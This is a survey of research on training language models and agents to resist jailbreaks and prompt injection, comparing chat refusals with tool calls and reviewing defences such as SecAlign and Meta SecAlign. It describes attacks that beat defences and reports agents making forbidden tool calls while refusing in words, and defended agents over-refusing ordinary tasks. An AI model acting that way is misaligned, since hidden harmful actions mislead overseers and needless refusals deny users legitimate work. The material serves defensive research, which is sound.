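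Han and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker against each defended model, rewarding the attacker when the model gave a harmful answer. On 100 other requests, the consistency-trained models resisted nearly 99% of the time.

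The advantage is either about 12 or about 86 percentage points, because the paper reports conflicting results for the baseline, which used SFT on the teacher's answers to the plain requests. The abstract reports that the baseline defended successfully 87% of the time, but the introduction reports that the attacker succeeded on 87% of the harmful behaviours.

The 99% resistance to an attacker that trained on the target is still stronger evidence than there is for any of the preference losses. But it comes from one small attacker with a fixed training budget, and a more capable attacker might find disguises that this one missed. The comparison with SFT also doesn't show whether consistency training beats DPO.

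Over-refusal is a particular concern because every disguise in the jailbreak training data hid a harmful request, so a model could learn to refuse role-play and fiction in general. For the jailbreak task, Han and colleagues list attack success as the safety measure, along with benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following. The consistency-trained models largely kept their scores on those benchmarks, while the SFT version lost 28 points on mathematics in one case. Testing the models on harmless requests in the same fictional framings would show whether they over-refuse, and running the same attacker against DPO, Balanced DPO and dual-objective models would allow a fair comparison of the methods.

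## Experiments comparing refusals in chat with actions in tools

The redesigned losses train models on written answers, and most of their tests also score written answers. But a user can ask an agent to take a harmful action, such as sending a phishing email instead of just drafting one, and refusals learned on text may not carry over to such actions.

### The first agent tests

For *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 openly malicious tasks in areas such as fraud, harassment and cybercrime, and expanded them to 440 by varying the detail and adding hints. Each task requires two to eight tools, all harmless imitations. The harm score is the average share of a task's checks that the agent passes, such as whether it emailed the right person. An agent usually scores zero whether it refuses a task or accepts it and carries it out badly, so the team also counted refusals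 and wrote a harmless version of every task.

Many models of the time accepted the harmful tasks without any jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of them and had a harm score of 82%. GPT-4o refused 49% and scored 48%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85% and scored 14%. A fixed jailbreak template, which needs only ordinary access and was used once per task, raised the score to 73% for GPT-4o and 69% for Claude. The template removed most of Claude's refusals without reducing its skill. On the tasks it still accepted, the jailbroken Claude scored 82%, the same as on the harmless twins.

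These results don't show whether tools or a general willingness to help led the models to comply, because a model that accepts a task as an agent might also have accepted it in chat. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) compares the two settings using 100 harmful behaviours for agents that control a web browser. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), GPT-4o gave harmful results 12% of the time in chat and 74% of the time as a browser agent asked directly. Combining several attacks raised the agent's rate to 100%. The survey also describes another web agent that complied with 47% of malicious tasks, all of which the underlying model refused in chat.

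### Newer models on harmful tasks

Later models have lower harm scores on AgentHarm. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 11% for GPT-5, 9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 Thinking model and 2% for the 30-billion-parameter one. But the 30-billion-parameter model over-refused heavily, rejecting 34% of the harmless versions of the tasks as well as 98% of the harmful ones.

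The scores are hard to compare across studies. GPT-4o scored 31% in this test and 48% in the original one. Agarwal and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task, probably because these two models had no refusal tool. GPT-5 scored 68% on the harmless versions of the tasks and only 11% on the harmful ones, so it must have held back on many harmful tasks in some other way.

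Refusal rates still vary a lot between models. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) analysed AgentHarm runs from seven models. Only two of the models refused more than 80% of the harmful tasks before the researchers applied their own safety gate.

A model's refusals can also depend on superficial features of the task. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to attack vulnerable web pages. When crude test pages appeared under the addresses of real websites, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. The team then placed the vulnerable pages inside real government, health, power and transport websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused, while GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time. Jones and colleagues think models rely too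 much on the web address to decide what is real, and some of their realistic tests showed the agent a local address instead of the true one.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

An agent's text can contradict its tool calls in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. They tested six commercial and open models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six regulated fields, such as finance and law. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field used jailbreak wording, and the other two were plain requests. Fixed rules in code determined which calls were forbidden, so the count of forbidden calls did not depend on a judge model.

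Under a neutral system prompt, Claude made a forbidden call in 20% of runs and the other five models did so in 67% to 79%. Adding a safety reminder to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool cut the rate to 5% for Claude and to between 27% and 62% for the others. Even with the reminder, models made a forbidden call and then refused in words in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs that ended in a refusal.

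Many of these cases may be less contradictory than they sound. The scoring covers only the final message, after all tool calls have finished, and a refusal doesn't count if that message reveals private data. A model that looked up a patient's record and then declined to share its contents would therefore count as refusing while acting. Such a lookup is still a breach in many workplaces, but the user doesn't get the data.

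Claude's lead also has more than one possible explanation. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs under the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is mainly tool avoidance. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, and restricting the comparison to runs with calls excludes those responses. Distinguishing caution from a general reluctance to use tools would require knowing how often Claude uses them on legitimate requests.

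### The same requests in chat and with tools

*Mind the GAP* gave the models tools in every run, so its results don't show whether the models would have refused the same requests in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) compared chat with tool use, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in sets of three: a chat version without tools, a version with ordinary tools, and a version with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. Half of the sets (384) are harmful, and the other half are harmless.

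Each field has five tools, and each tool has one forbidden use, for a total of 20 forbidden uses. A short program checks every call for signs such as a request for protected health data or a missing approval. These checks also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the results.

The main measure is how many of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe call in the tool version. Refusing more or less often in chat doesn't by itself change a model's result. The fourth column, calculated from the published rates, shows how often the model made unsafe calls on the harmful requests it did not refuse in chat.

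| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat, but they did so less often than on other requests. Llama's rate was less than half as high on the requests it had refused. For Qwen, a refusal in chat is a poor predictor of what it will do with tools.

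Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rates are not evidence that it chooses its actions carefully. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the calls made on harmful requests were unsafe.

Adding pressure to the tool prompts raised the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral. The share stayed the same for Llama and Command R, and fell slightly for Gemma.

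Safety reminders in the system prompt, which take almost no extra compute, helped much more, though unevenly. Compared with a neutral prompt, they cut the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, from 63% to 39% for Qwen, from 8% to 4% for Command R and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. The chat runs had the same reminders, so the set of refused requests could differ between the neutral and reminder prompts.

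### The refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause. As a language model processes text, each layer reads and updates a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals, and adding it made models refuse harmless requests.

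To find the direction, one averages the residual stream over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, at the last position before the model answers, and subtracts:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r. The strength of the signal for a new prompt with residual stream x is then

s = r · x

Gupta and colleagues measured the signal s for matched prompts with and without tools. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker on average when tools were available; the fifth, Llama, showed no clear change. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. The area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.86, meaning a randomly chosen unsafe run had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe run 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

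They then tested whether restoring the signal would prevent the unsafe calls. If s_chat is the strength on the matched chat prompt, the intervention replaces x with

x + (s_chat − s) · r

For example, if the signal is 5 in chat and 2 with tools, the intervention adds 3 units of r and changes nothing else. The table shows what happened to calls that were unsafe before the intervention.

| Model | No longer unsafe | Of which: made a safe call | Of which: made no call |
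|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% |

The last two columns are shares of all the originally unsafe calls, and they don't always add up because of rounding. Most of the improvement came from models no longer calling tools. Of the calls they still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. Gemma's 90% is based on only about 40 unsafe runs, and nearly all of the change came from the model making no call.

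Strengthening the signal further had a similar drawback. An increase large enough to cut Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 1% of harmful requests also cut its tool use on harmless requests from 51% to 5%. A smaller increase lowered unsafe calls to 17% with no loss of harmless tool use. A developer could therefore use the signal to flag risky runs and perhaps to reduce unsafe calls a little, but not to reliably stop them.

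It's unclear whether the team found the right direction in every model. Removing it should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command R, Mistral and Llama. But in Qwen, refusals of harmful chat requests rose from 78% to 94%, and in Gemma they rose from 66% to 100% under a variant of the procedure. Only Command R's direction passed a check by Arditi and colleagues for side effects on harmless prompts. The direction may therefore partly track how harmful a request looks, and a better one might have prevented more unsafe calls. The test is even less informative for Llama, because tools hadn't weakened its signal.

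### Does the wording explain the gap?

The strongest objection to the October study is that its tool versions change the request as well as adding tools. The tool prompts include an instruction to use a particular tool, which could by itself make compliance more likely, and the chat prompts never mention one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the remaining failures to tool access specifically. The chat refusals are also hard to interpret, because a model without tools can't fetch a student's record. Its answer "I can't fulfill that request" may reflect a lack of access as much as a refusal to help.

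Other experiments show that wording can have a large effect. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters a tool that fetches a web page. They kept the page address fixed and tested every combination of three edits to the harmful request: replacing the topic with neutral words, replacing the requested action with neutral words, and removing a detail such as "step by step". Averaged over models and combinations, replacing the requested action, such as explaining how to produce something, changed the rate of tool calls by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the topic and 7 for removing the detail. These edits change a request more than a paraphrase would, because they alter its meaning, but the 19-point effect is larger than the whole gap for Gemma or Command R.

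Naming the tools in a request seems to matter less. *Mind the GAP* has two versions of each request, one that names the tools and one that only describes the goal. Five of the six models made forbidden calls at statistically indistinguishable rates on the two versions, and GPT-5.2's rates differed by 10 points. This comparison doesn't include a version without tools, so it addresses only part of the objection.

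Differences in wording also can't explain why a model refuses in writing but makes an unsafe call in response to the same prompt. In one of Gupta and colleagues' examples, a user asks Gemma to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. Gemma writes that it cannot do so and asks for a patient number, but in the same turn it calls the record tool with a made-up number and requests protected health data. Nawal and colleagues found that a written refusal accompanied about a third of the calls their models made on harmful requests. Their tool only reads a page, so these calls do little damage, but they show that the written answer is a poor record of what the agent did.

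The gap between words and actions is real, but 10% to 52% is probably not a reliable measure of how much tools add to it. A better test would send identical prompts with tools on and off, and count only chat refusals that give a safety reason.

Refusal training on text carries over to tool calls to some extent. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, models called the page tool on 8% to 90% of harmful requests and 95% to 100% of harmless requests with the same address, so the harmfulness of the request affected whether they made the call. The team then fine-tuned models to refuse the harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training answers. This reduced harmful calls in three combinations of model and training recipe that kept using the tool for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained in all three, and each result comes from a single training run.

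### Preference training on whole sequences of actions

Developers can also include an agent's actions in the comparisons used for training. Agarwal and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained agents by comparing whole runs, including the plans, tool calls and final answer. Their agent writes a plan, can then write a safety check, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. Refusing is a tool call that ends the run, so training can reward or discourage it like any other action.

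For each training task, the agent makes four attempts. A judge model, GPT-4o, compares every pair of attempts and picks the safer and more appropriate one, or declares a tie. The preference reward for attempt i is

R(i) = sum of P(i, j) over the other three attempts j

where P is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reward therefore ranges from 0 to 3. Smaller terms reward correct formatting and penalise long turns. A reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The method uses preferences as RLHF does, but it takes them straight from the judge without fitting a reward model.

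One training example involved a harmless question about research on sound therapy. Of the agent's four attempts, one found and read a relevant file and scored 2.5, two answered from memory and scored 1 and 0.5, and one refused and scored 2. The refusal scored above the average of 1.5, so training on this group would have made the agent refuse the question more often, even though the judge had instructions to prefer helping in borderline cases.

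The team trained four open models on about 2,000 tasks from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark and tested them on other tasks. The table compares each model before and after training. The first three columns of results come from AgentHarm. The last gives the success rate of attacks that add an instruction to use a sensitive tool to the user's prompt.

| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Attacks in the user's prompt |
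|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% → 9% | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 9% → 8% | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% |
| Phi-4 | 6% → 9% | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 2% → 3% | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% |

Only Qwen2.5 became clearly safer on AgentHarm. The two Qwen3 models had little room to improve there, though both resisted the added instructions better. Phi-4 had refused far too many harmless tasks, and training corrected this but made the model somewhat less safe. After training, prompt injections planted in tool outputs succeeded less often on the three Qwen models and more often on Phi-4.

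Training also preserved or improved some ordinary abilities. Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of harmless multi-turn tool use rose from 21% to 28.5%. In a privacy test, its rate of leaking sensitive information fell from 32% to 26%, and its answers became slightly more helpful.

The size of the safety gain is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 training six times with identical settings. Harm scores ranged from 3% to 15%, and refusals of harmless tasks from 8% to 31%. All six harm scores were below the original model's 18%, which is good evidence of some improvement. But success rates for attacks in the user's prompt ranged from 29% to 56%, and one of the six runs was no better than the original model on this measure.

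The team also tested whether comparing attempts works better than having the judge label each one separately as appropriate or inappropriate. When all four attempts get the same label, the agent has nothing to learn from, whereas pairwise comparisons can still rank them. The model trained on separate labels had a harm score of 14% and refused 79% of harmful tasks, both within the range of the six repeated runs. It did worse than all six on the quality of its work on harmless tasks and against attacks planted in tool outputs, which succeeded 44% of the time. Pairwise comparison may therefore work better, but the evidence is weak because the team trained only one model on separate labels.

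Much of an agent's safety may come from its instructions and available actions rather than its training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions and refusal tool without further training, its harm score fell from 31% to 7%, though it refused 19% of harmless tasks. The open models had this setup both before and after training, so it can't explain their gains. However, those gains were measured against untrained agents, and the study didn't include a version trained on the same tasks with refusals in text alone. It also didn't test the trained agents against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker keeps changing the request until the agent acts.

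## Experiments with preference training against prompt injection

Training an agent to refuse harmful tasks does little to teach it to resist prompt injection, where it should ignore the planted instruction and finish the user's task. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that ordinary alignment gives no protection against prompt injection. Their strongest attacks succeeded against the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in 89% and 97% of tests, respectively. They propose training models directly to ignore planted instructions, using preference pairs in which neither answer is a refusal.

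### How SecAlign builds a pair

SecAlign starts from a public collection of instructions, each with an answer and sometimes with data to work on. It takes an entry that has data and pastes the instruction from another, randomly picked entry into that data. The answer to the original instruction becomes the chosen answer, and the answer to the pasted instruction becomes the rejected one. Nobody has to write attacks or label answers, because the answer to the original instruction is always the better one.

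For example, a user might ask for a recipe for the dish named in the data. The data contains the word "Omelette", followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The chosen answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is a short history of yoga. Both answers are harmless, and the history is wrong only because the question came from the data rather than the user.

DPO then widens the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected answers. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 7B, training only to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to −140, while DPO lowered it to about −300 without making the chosen answers less likely.

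DPO may suit defense against prompt injection better than it suits training refusals. The chosen answer is one the model would readily give if the planted text were absent, so training doesn't have to teach a new kind of answer. The chosen and rejected answers are also usually about unrelated subjects, whereas Razin and colleagues traced the collapse of refusals to pairs of answers that the model represented similarly.

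### SecAlign against imitation training

StruQ, an earlier defence, trains models on the same kind of injected prompts, but only to imitate the good answer. Comparing it with SecAlign is fairly close to the matched test of SFT and DPO that is missing for jailbreaks, because both defences used the same starting models and public dataset. The strongest attacks used the target model's weights to search for weaknesses.

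The main test used 208 prompts that included data, with a planted instruction to print a fixed word. Against StruQ, the best of three automated attacks succeeded 27% of the time on Mistral and 45% on Llama. Against SecAlign, it succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral and 8% on Llama. SecAlign also preserved the models' scores on a general test of answer quality, while StruQ lowered the Llama model's score by about 4.5 points.

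Printing a fixed word is a narrow goal, so Chen and colleagues also ran a benchmark called SEP, which has about 9,100 different planted tasks. Attacks with fixed wording succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B between 40% and 64% of the time, depending on where in the data the planted text appeared. SecAlign cut this to between 4% and 11%. StruQ cut it to 2% or less, but its answers to the legitimate tasks won only 19% of comparisons with the original model's, compared with 47% for SecAlign (50% would mean equal quality). The StruQ model often responded to neither the user nor the attacker.

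The preference loss also affected how often attacks succeeded. On Llama 7B, an optimised-suffix attack succeeded 15% of the time after DPO, 34% after ORPO and 9% after KTO, a method that learns from answers individually labelled good or bad. KTO took five times as long to train as DPO. Usefulness was about the same for all three.

Almost all of these tests used a single legitimate instruction followed by data. Chen and colleagues warned that they didn't know how useful SecAlign models would be with several legitimate instructions, which is what agents normally handle. They also noted that the defence worked best when the planted text came at the end of the data, as it did throughout training.

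### AgentDojo

Testing an agent requires measuring both whether the attack works and whether the agent still does its job. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. Its first version paired these tasks with attackers' goals, such as sending the user's money to a stranger, to create 629 security tests. Later versions have 949.

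Programs inspect the state of the simulated software to determine whether the agent completed its task and whether the attack succeeded. A judge model would be a poor choice because the planted text might fool it too. The benchmark measures the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, the share it completes correctly during an attack, and the attack success rate.

The completion rate is needed to interpret the other figures. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak models often fail at the attacker's task too. In an extreme case, *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0% on its version of the benchmark for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, which completed just 2 of 40 harmless tasks.

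### Meta SecAlign and the separate input role

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the original recipe to the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. The attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero, but the agent completed only 6.2% of its tasks, down from 59.8%, which confirmed a problem that the first paper had left uncertain.

Their explanation is that the planted instruction always came last in training, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's prompt, the developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the request and produced an empty answer.

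Meta SecAlign keeps the DPO loss but changes the preference pairs. It puts the planted text at the beginning of the data about half the time. It also has the model generate both answers. The chosen answer is its response to the clean prompt, and the rejected answer is its response to the planted task alone. Using the model's own answers avoids training it to change its style, as do the self-written refusals in the Bilibili recipe.

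The prompt format also separates trusted from untrusted text. Chat models already distinguish system messages, which come from the developer, from user messages. Meta SecAlign adds an "input" role for web pages, emails and tool outputs. The agent's software assigns the role based on the text's source, and the model learns to treat everything in that role as data. This works only if the software can identify the source of each text and prevent an attacker from breaking out of the input message.

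The table shows how the pairs affected Llama 3.3 70B. All the trained versions used the input role, so the role cannot explain the differences between them.

| Source of the answers | Position of planted text in training | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Older dataset (original SecAlign) | Always last | 6.2% | 0% |
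| Older dataset | Varied | 15.5% | 0% |
| The model itself | Always last | 15.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| The model itself (Meta SecAlign) | Varied | 84.5% | 1.9% |

Neither change was enough by itself. The three versions with a perfect security score of zero were nearly useless as agents, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could tell the user's instructions from the attacker's. GPT-5's answers were high quality but gave weaker protection than the model's own answers.

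The rise in task completion from 59.8% to 84.5% is probably not a general benefit of security training. In the logs, the original model often failed to produce a working tool call or repeatedly restarted the same calls, and the training happened to remove these faults. On three other models, completion fell by one to two points. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, for example, it fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. The AgentDojo runs also repeated the user's request after the tool output, which by itself helps against attacks. Without the repetition, attack success on the 70-billion-parameter Llama still fell from 23.0% to 2.3%.

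Results on web browsing were similar, although the samples are small. The defended Llama completed 59.5% of 37 harmless tasks, one fewer than before training (62.2%). Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model could still work with text that contains instructions. When asked to rewrite sentences such as commands, the original model did so correctly 19.8% of the time and often obeyed the command instead. Meta SecAlign rewrote them correctly 78.9% of the time.

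Some attacks with fixed wording still work when they differ from those used in training. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports that Meta SecAlign stopped every planted instruction meant to take effect immediately, but 11.8% of those designed to take effect later in the conversation succeeded. When the delayed instructions took effect, the planted text was already part of the conversation history, and the new message came from the real user. On a newer agent benchmark, *AgentDyn* (2026) found that Meta SecAlign improved usefulness but reduced attack success only slightly.

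### The Autonomy Tax

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) draw the much broader conclusion that defence training as currently practised destroys agents' competence and fails to stop sophisticated attacks. They ran defended and undefended models on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, allowing up to ten steps per task. They added attack-like phrases to some tool outputs, but the agent saw none of these before its first step.

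| Model | Refused at first step | Invalid first action | Reported completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

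In one first-step refusal, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. The SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although the prompt gave it tools to do so and nothing suspicious had appeared yet.

However, Li and Zhao trained these SecAlign models themselves, and the chosen answers in their pairs differ from the original ones. In their example, a file contains a planted command and the user asks for the file's contents. The chosen answer says that the model cannot execute instructions from files and warns that the file seems to contain an attack. The original recipe's chosen answer would have carried out the user's task. If that example is typical of their 30,000 pairs, as they say it is, they trained the models to refuse in agent settings, which makes the refusals much less surprising.

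Meta SecAlign also uses DPO, and it refused none of the tasks at the first step, which is good evidence that preference training needn't make agents refuse. The comparison is slightly inexact because Meta SecAlign starts from Llama 3.1, while the baseline in the table is Llama 3. The experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama are stronger evidence, because the same model trained with the same loss became either a nearly useless agent or a capable one, depending on the preference pairs. They also show that the original SecAlign recipe damages agents by making them give empty answers rather than refuse. Li and Zhao are right that a defence can look harmless in single-turn tests and still ruin an agent.

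Their account of how the damage spreads is less convincing. They argue that a failure at the first step traps the agent in a loop of retries from which it cannot recover. But the StruQ version of Llama failed at the first step on 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so it must have recovered from most of those failures. Mistral with SecAlign began more than half of its tasks with a valid action but completed only 1%, so much of the damage came after the first step. In one case, the agent checked a bank balance correctly and then declined nine times in a row to make the transfer the user had asked for.

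The completion rates probably measure how often the agents stopped within ten steps, not how often they succeeded. Li and Zhao define completion as finishing with the correct result, yet in every row the completed tasks and the timeouts add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no room for agents that finished with a wrong answer. It is also hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model solved 86.6% of tasks on which the best commercial models of 2024 managed less than 66%. The 2-out-of-40 result in *DefenseComposer* also casts doubt on that figure, though it may be too pessimistic because the model failed at least partly by writing its tool calls in the wrong format. A fall to 1% is disastrous whether the rates measure success or only stopping, but Meta SecAlign's 85.6% shows only that it usually stopped within the limit.

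### Counting refusals as security

Li and Zhao also tested the models on 350 hard prompts, made up of 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts containing words like "bypass". Llama 3 8B with SecAlign refused 26.7% of the attacks, compared with 82.7% for the original model. It also refused 24.6% of the harmless texts, while the original refused none. Li and Zhao conclude that defence training made the model less secure and more prone to over-refusal.

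The score counts only refusals as safe. That makes sense for jailbreaks, which SecAlign was not designed to stop. Many of the 289 prompts resemble jailbreaks, such as a harmful request presented as research for a novel. But the score is wrong for prompt injection. If a user asks for a translation of a text that contains a planted command, the best response is to translate the text, yet this would be scored as a successful attack.

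Much of the result also follows from how Li and Zhao chose the prompts. They picked 160 of the attacks because an undefended model had refused them and a defended one had complied. Those 160 make up 55% of the attacks, which is close to the 56-point fall in SecAlign's refusal rate on Llama. They chose the other 129 attacks because these had got past several defended models, and the harmless texts because defended models had refused them. Li and Zhao say that the set is for finding kinds of failure, not for estimating overall performance, but defended models were almost certain to do worse than the original model on these prompts.

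The same comparison lists Meta SecAlign as refusing 68.0% of attacks and 0.2% of harmless prompts. These figures seem to come from a different set, because one refusal among 61 prompts would be 1.6%. The appendix gives the same two figures for a set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmless.

The appendix also reports a test in which all tool outputs went into the input role, as Meta SecAlign's developers intended. The agent's completion rate was 89.7%, and it never refused or warned about an attack, although about a quarter of the tasks contained attack-like phrases. Li and Zhao take the lack of refusals and warnings as a sign that the defence was inactive. But the training rewards the model for ignoring such phrases and continuing without comment, so the result is equally compatible with a working defence. Checking whether the agent followed any planted instruction would distinguish between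 the two explanations.

They also object that developers would have to know which text is malicious before putting it in the input role. This misreads the design, which sorts text by source, so every web page goes into the input role whether or not it contains an attack. Sorting is still difficult when a user pastes a stranger's email into their own message, and Chen and colleagues accept that the defence can't help if the agent doesn't know which parts to trust.

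### When the attacker adapts

AgentDojo's standard attacks use fixed wording, and they failed against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 77% of the time even when it had no defence. A real attacker can keep rewriting the planted text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks that adapt in this way. The attacks beat all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

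The 12 defences included prompts that warn the model, filters that screen its inputs and methods that hide a secret test from the attacker. Three worked by further training of the model:

- Meta SecAlign was the only one of the 12 based on preference training. Its attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with the fixed attacks to 96%.
- StruQ, which uses imitation, failed in every case tested.
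- Circuit Breakers, a form of the representation rerouting that had done well against the reused jailbreaks of Zhao, Cai and colleagues, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests.

This is strong evidence that Meta SecAlign doesn't stop a determined attacker. It is weaker evidence about preference training in general, because it covers only one defence that uses preference training, and the other approaches did about as badly. Nasr and colleagues caution against ranking the defences by these results, since they tested different defences on different benchmarks.

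A reported rate of 2% therefore shows how a model handles particular texts written before the model existed. That can still be useful, because many real attackers will copy old attacks, but it gives almost no information about an attacker who studies the defence. Meta SecAlign's developers had measured part of this gap themselves. On the 208 prompts with the fixed word, attacks with fixed wording succeeded against their 70-billion-parameter model 0.5% of the time, and an optimised suffix succeeded 47.1% of the time. They now state that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

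Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to find the least compute-intensive successful attack, so a casual attacker may not reach their 96% success rate. An agent may also read a planted text only once, which prevents the attacker from refining it by trial and error on that agent. But anyone can download Meta SecAlign and test attacks on a private copy first. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, the human entrants together succeeded in every scenario, while an automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

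Newer defences train against stronger attacks or use a more detailed training signal. *SecOPD* (2026) replaces preference pairs with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities are used to correct them token by token, similar to the consistency training of Han and colleagues. On Qwen3.6-27B, an adaptive attack succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rates were 5.5% and 4.7%, so that benchmark alone would have shown little difference between the two defences. The 9.0% comes from the developers' own test with one attack method, and outsiders using other methods may well succeed more often.

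Another option is to keep preference pairs but search for new attacks during training. In 2024, Chen and colleagues ruled this out for SecAlign because they estimated it would take thousands of GPU-hours even on a small dataset. *SecPO* (2026) makes it practical for Llama 3.1 8B. One model proposes planted texts, another scores them, and the defended model is trained on the text that works best against its current version. Nasr and colleagues regard searching for attacks during training as the only method that has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, but it protected them only against the types of attack used in the search.

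## How much compute preference training takes

Compute limits which defences developers try. Chen and colleagues, for example, left attack searches out of SecAlign's training to save compute. Plain DPO on safety pairs takes far less compute, and can train a model with 8 billion parameters in less than two hours on one GPU. Sampling answers for reinforcement learning takes much more, as do the experiments and tests around the final run.

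### Counting operations per token

A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token it processes. A forward pass, which turns text into predictions, therefore takes about 2N FLOPs per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter and takes about 4N FLOPs per token. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare training methods. The rule leaves out the extra computation for attention, so its estimates are a little low for long documents.

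The table shows the rule applied to four methods, assuming that all the models are the same size and that a simple program scores the answers in GRPO.

| Step | SFT | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | – | – | 2N | 2N |
| Record the policy's probabilities before the update | – | – | – | 2N |
| Run the reference model | – | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Run the reward model | – | – | – | 2N |
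| Run the value model | – | – | – | 2N |
| Update the policy | 6N | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Update the value model | – | – | – | 6N |
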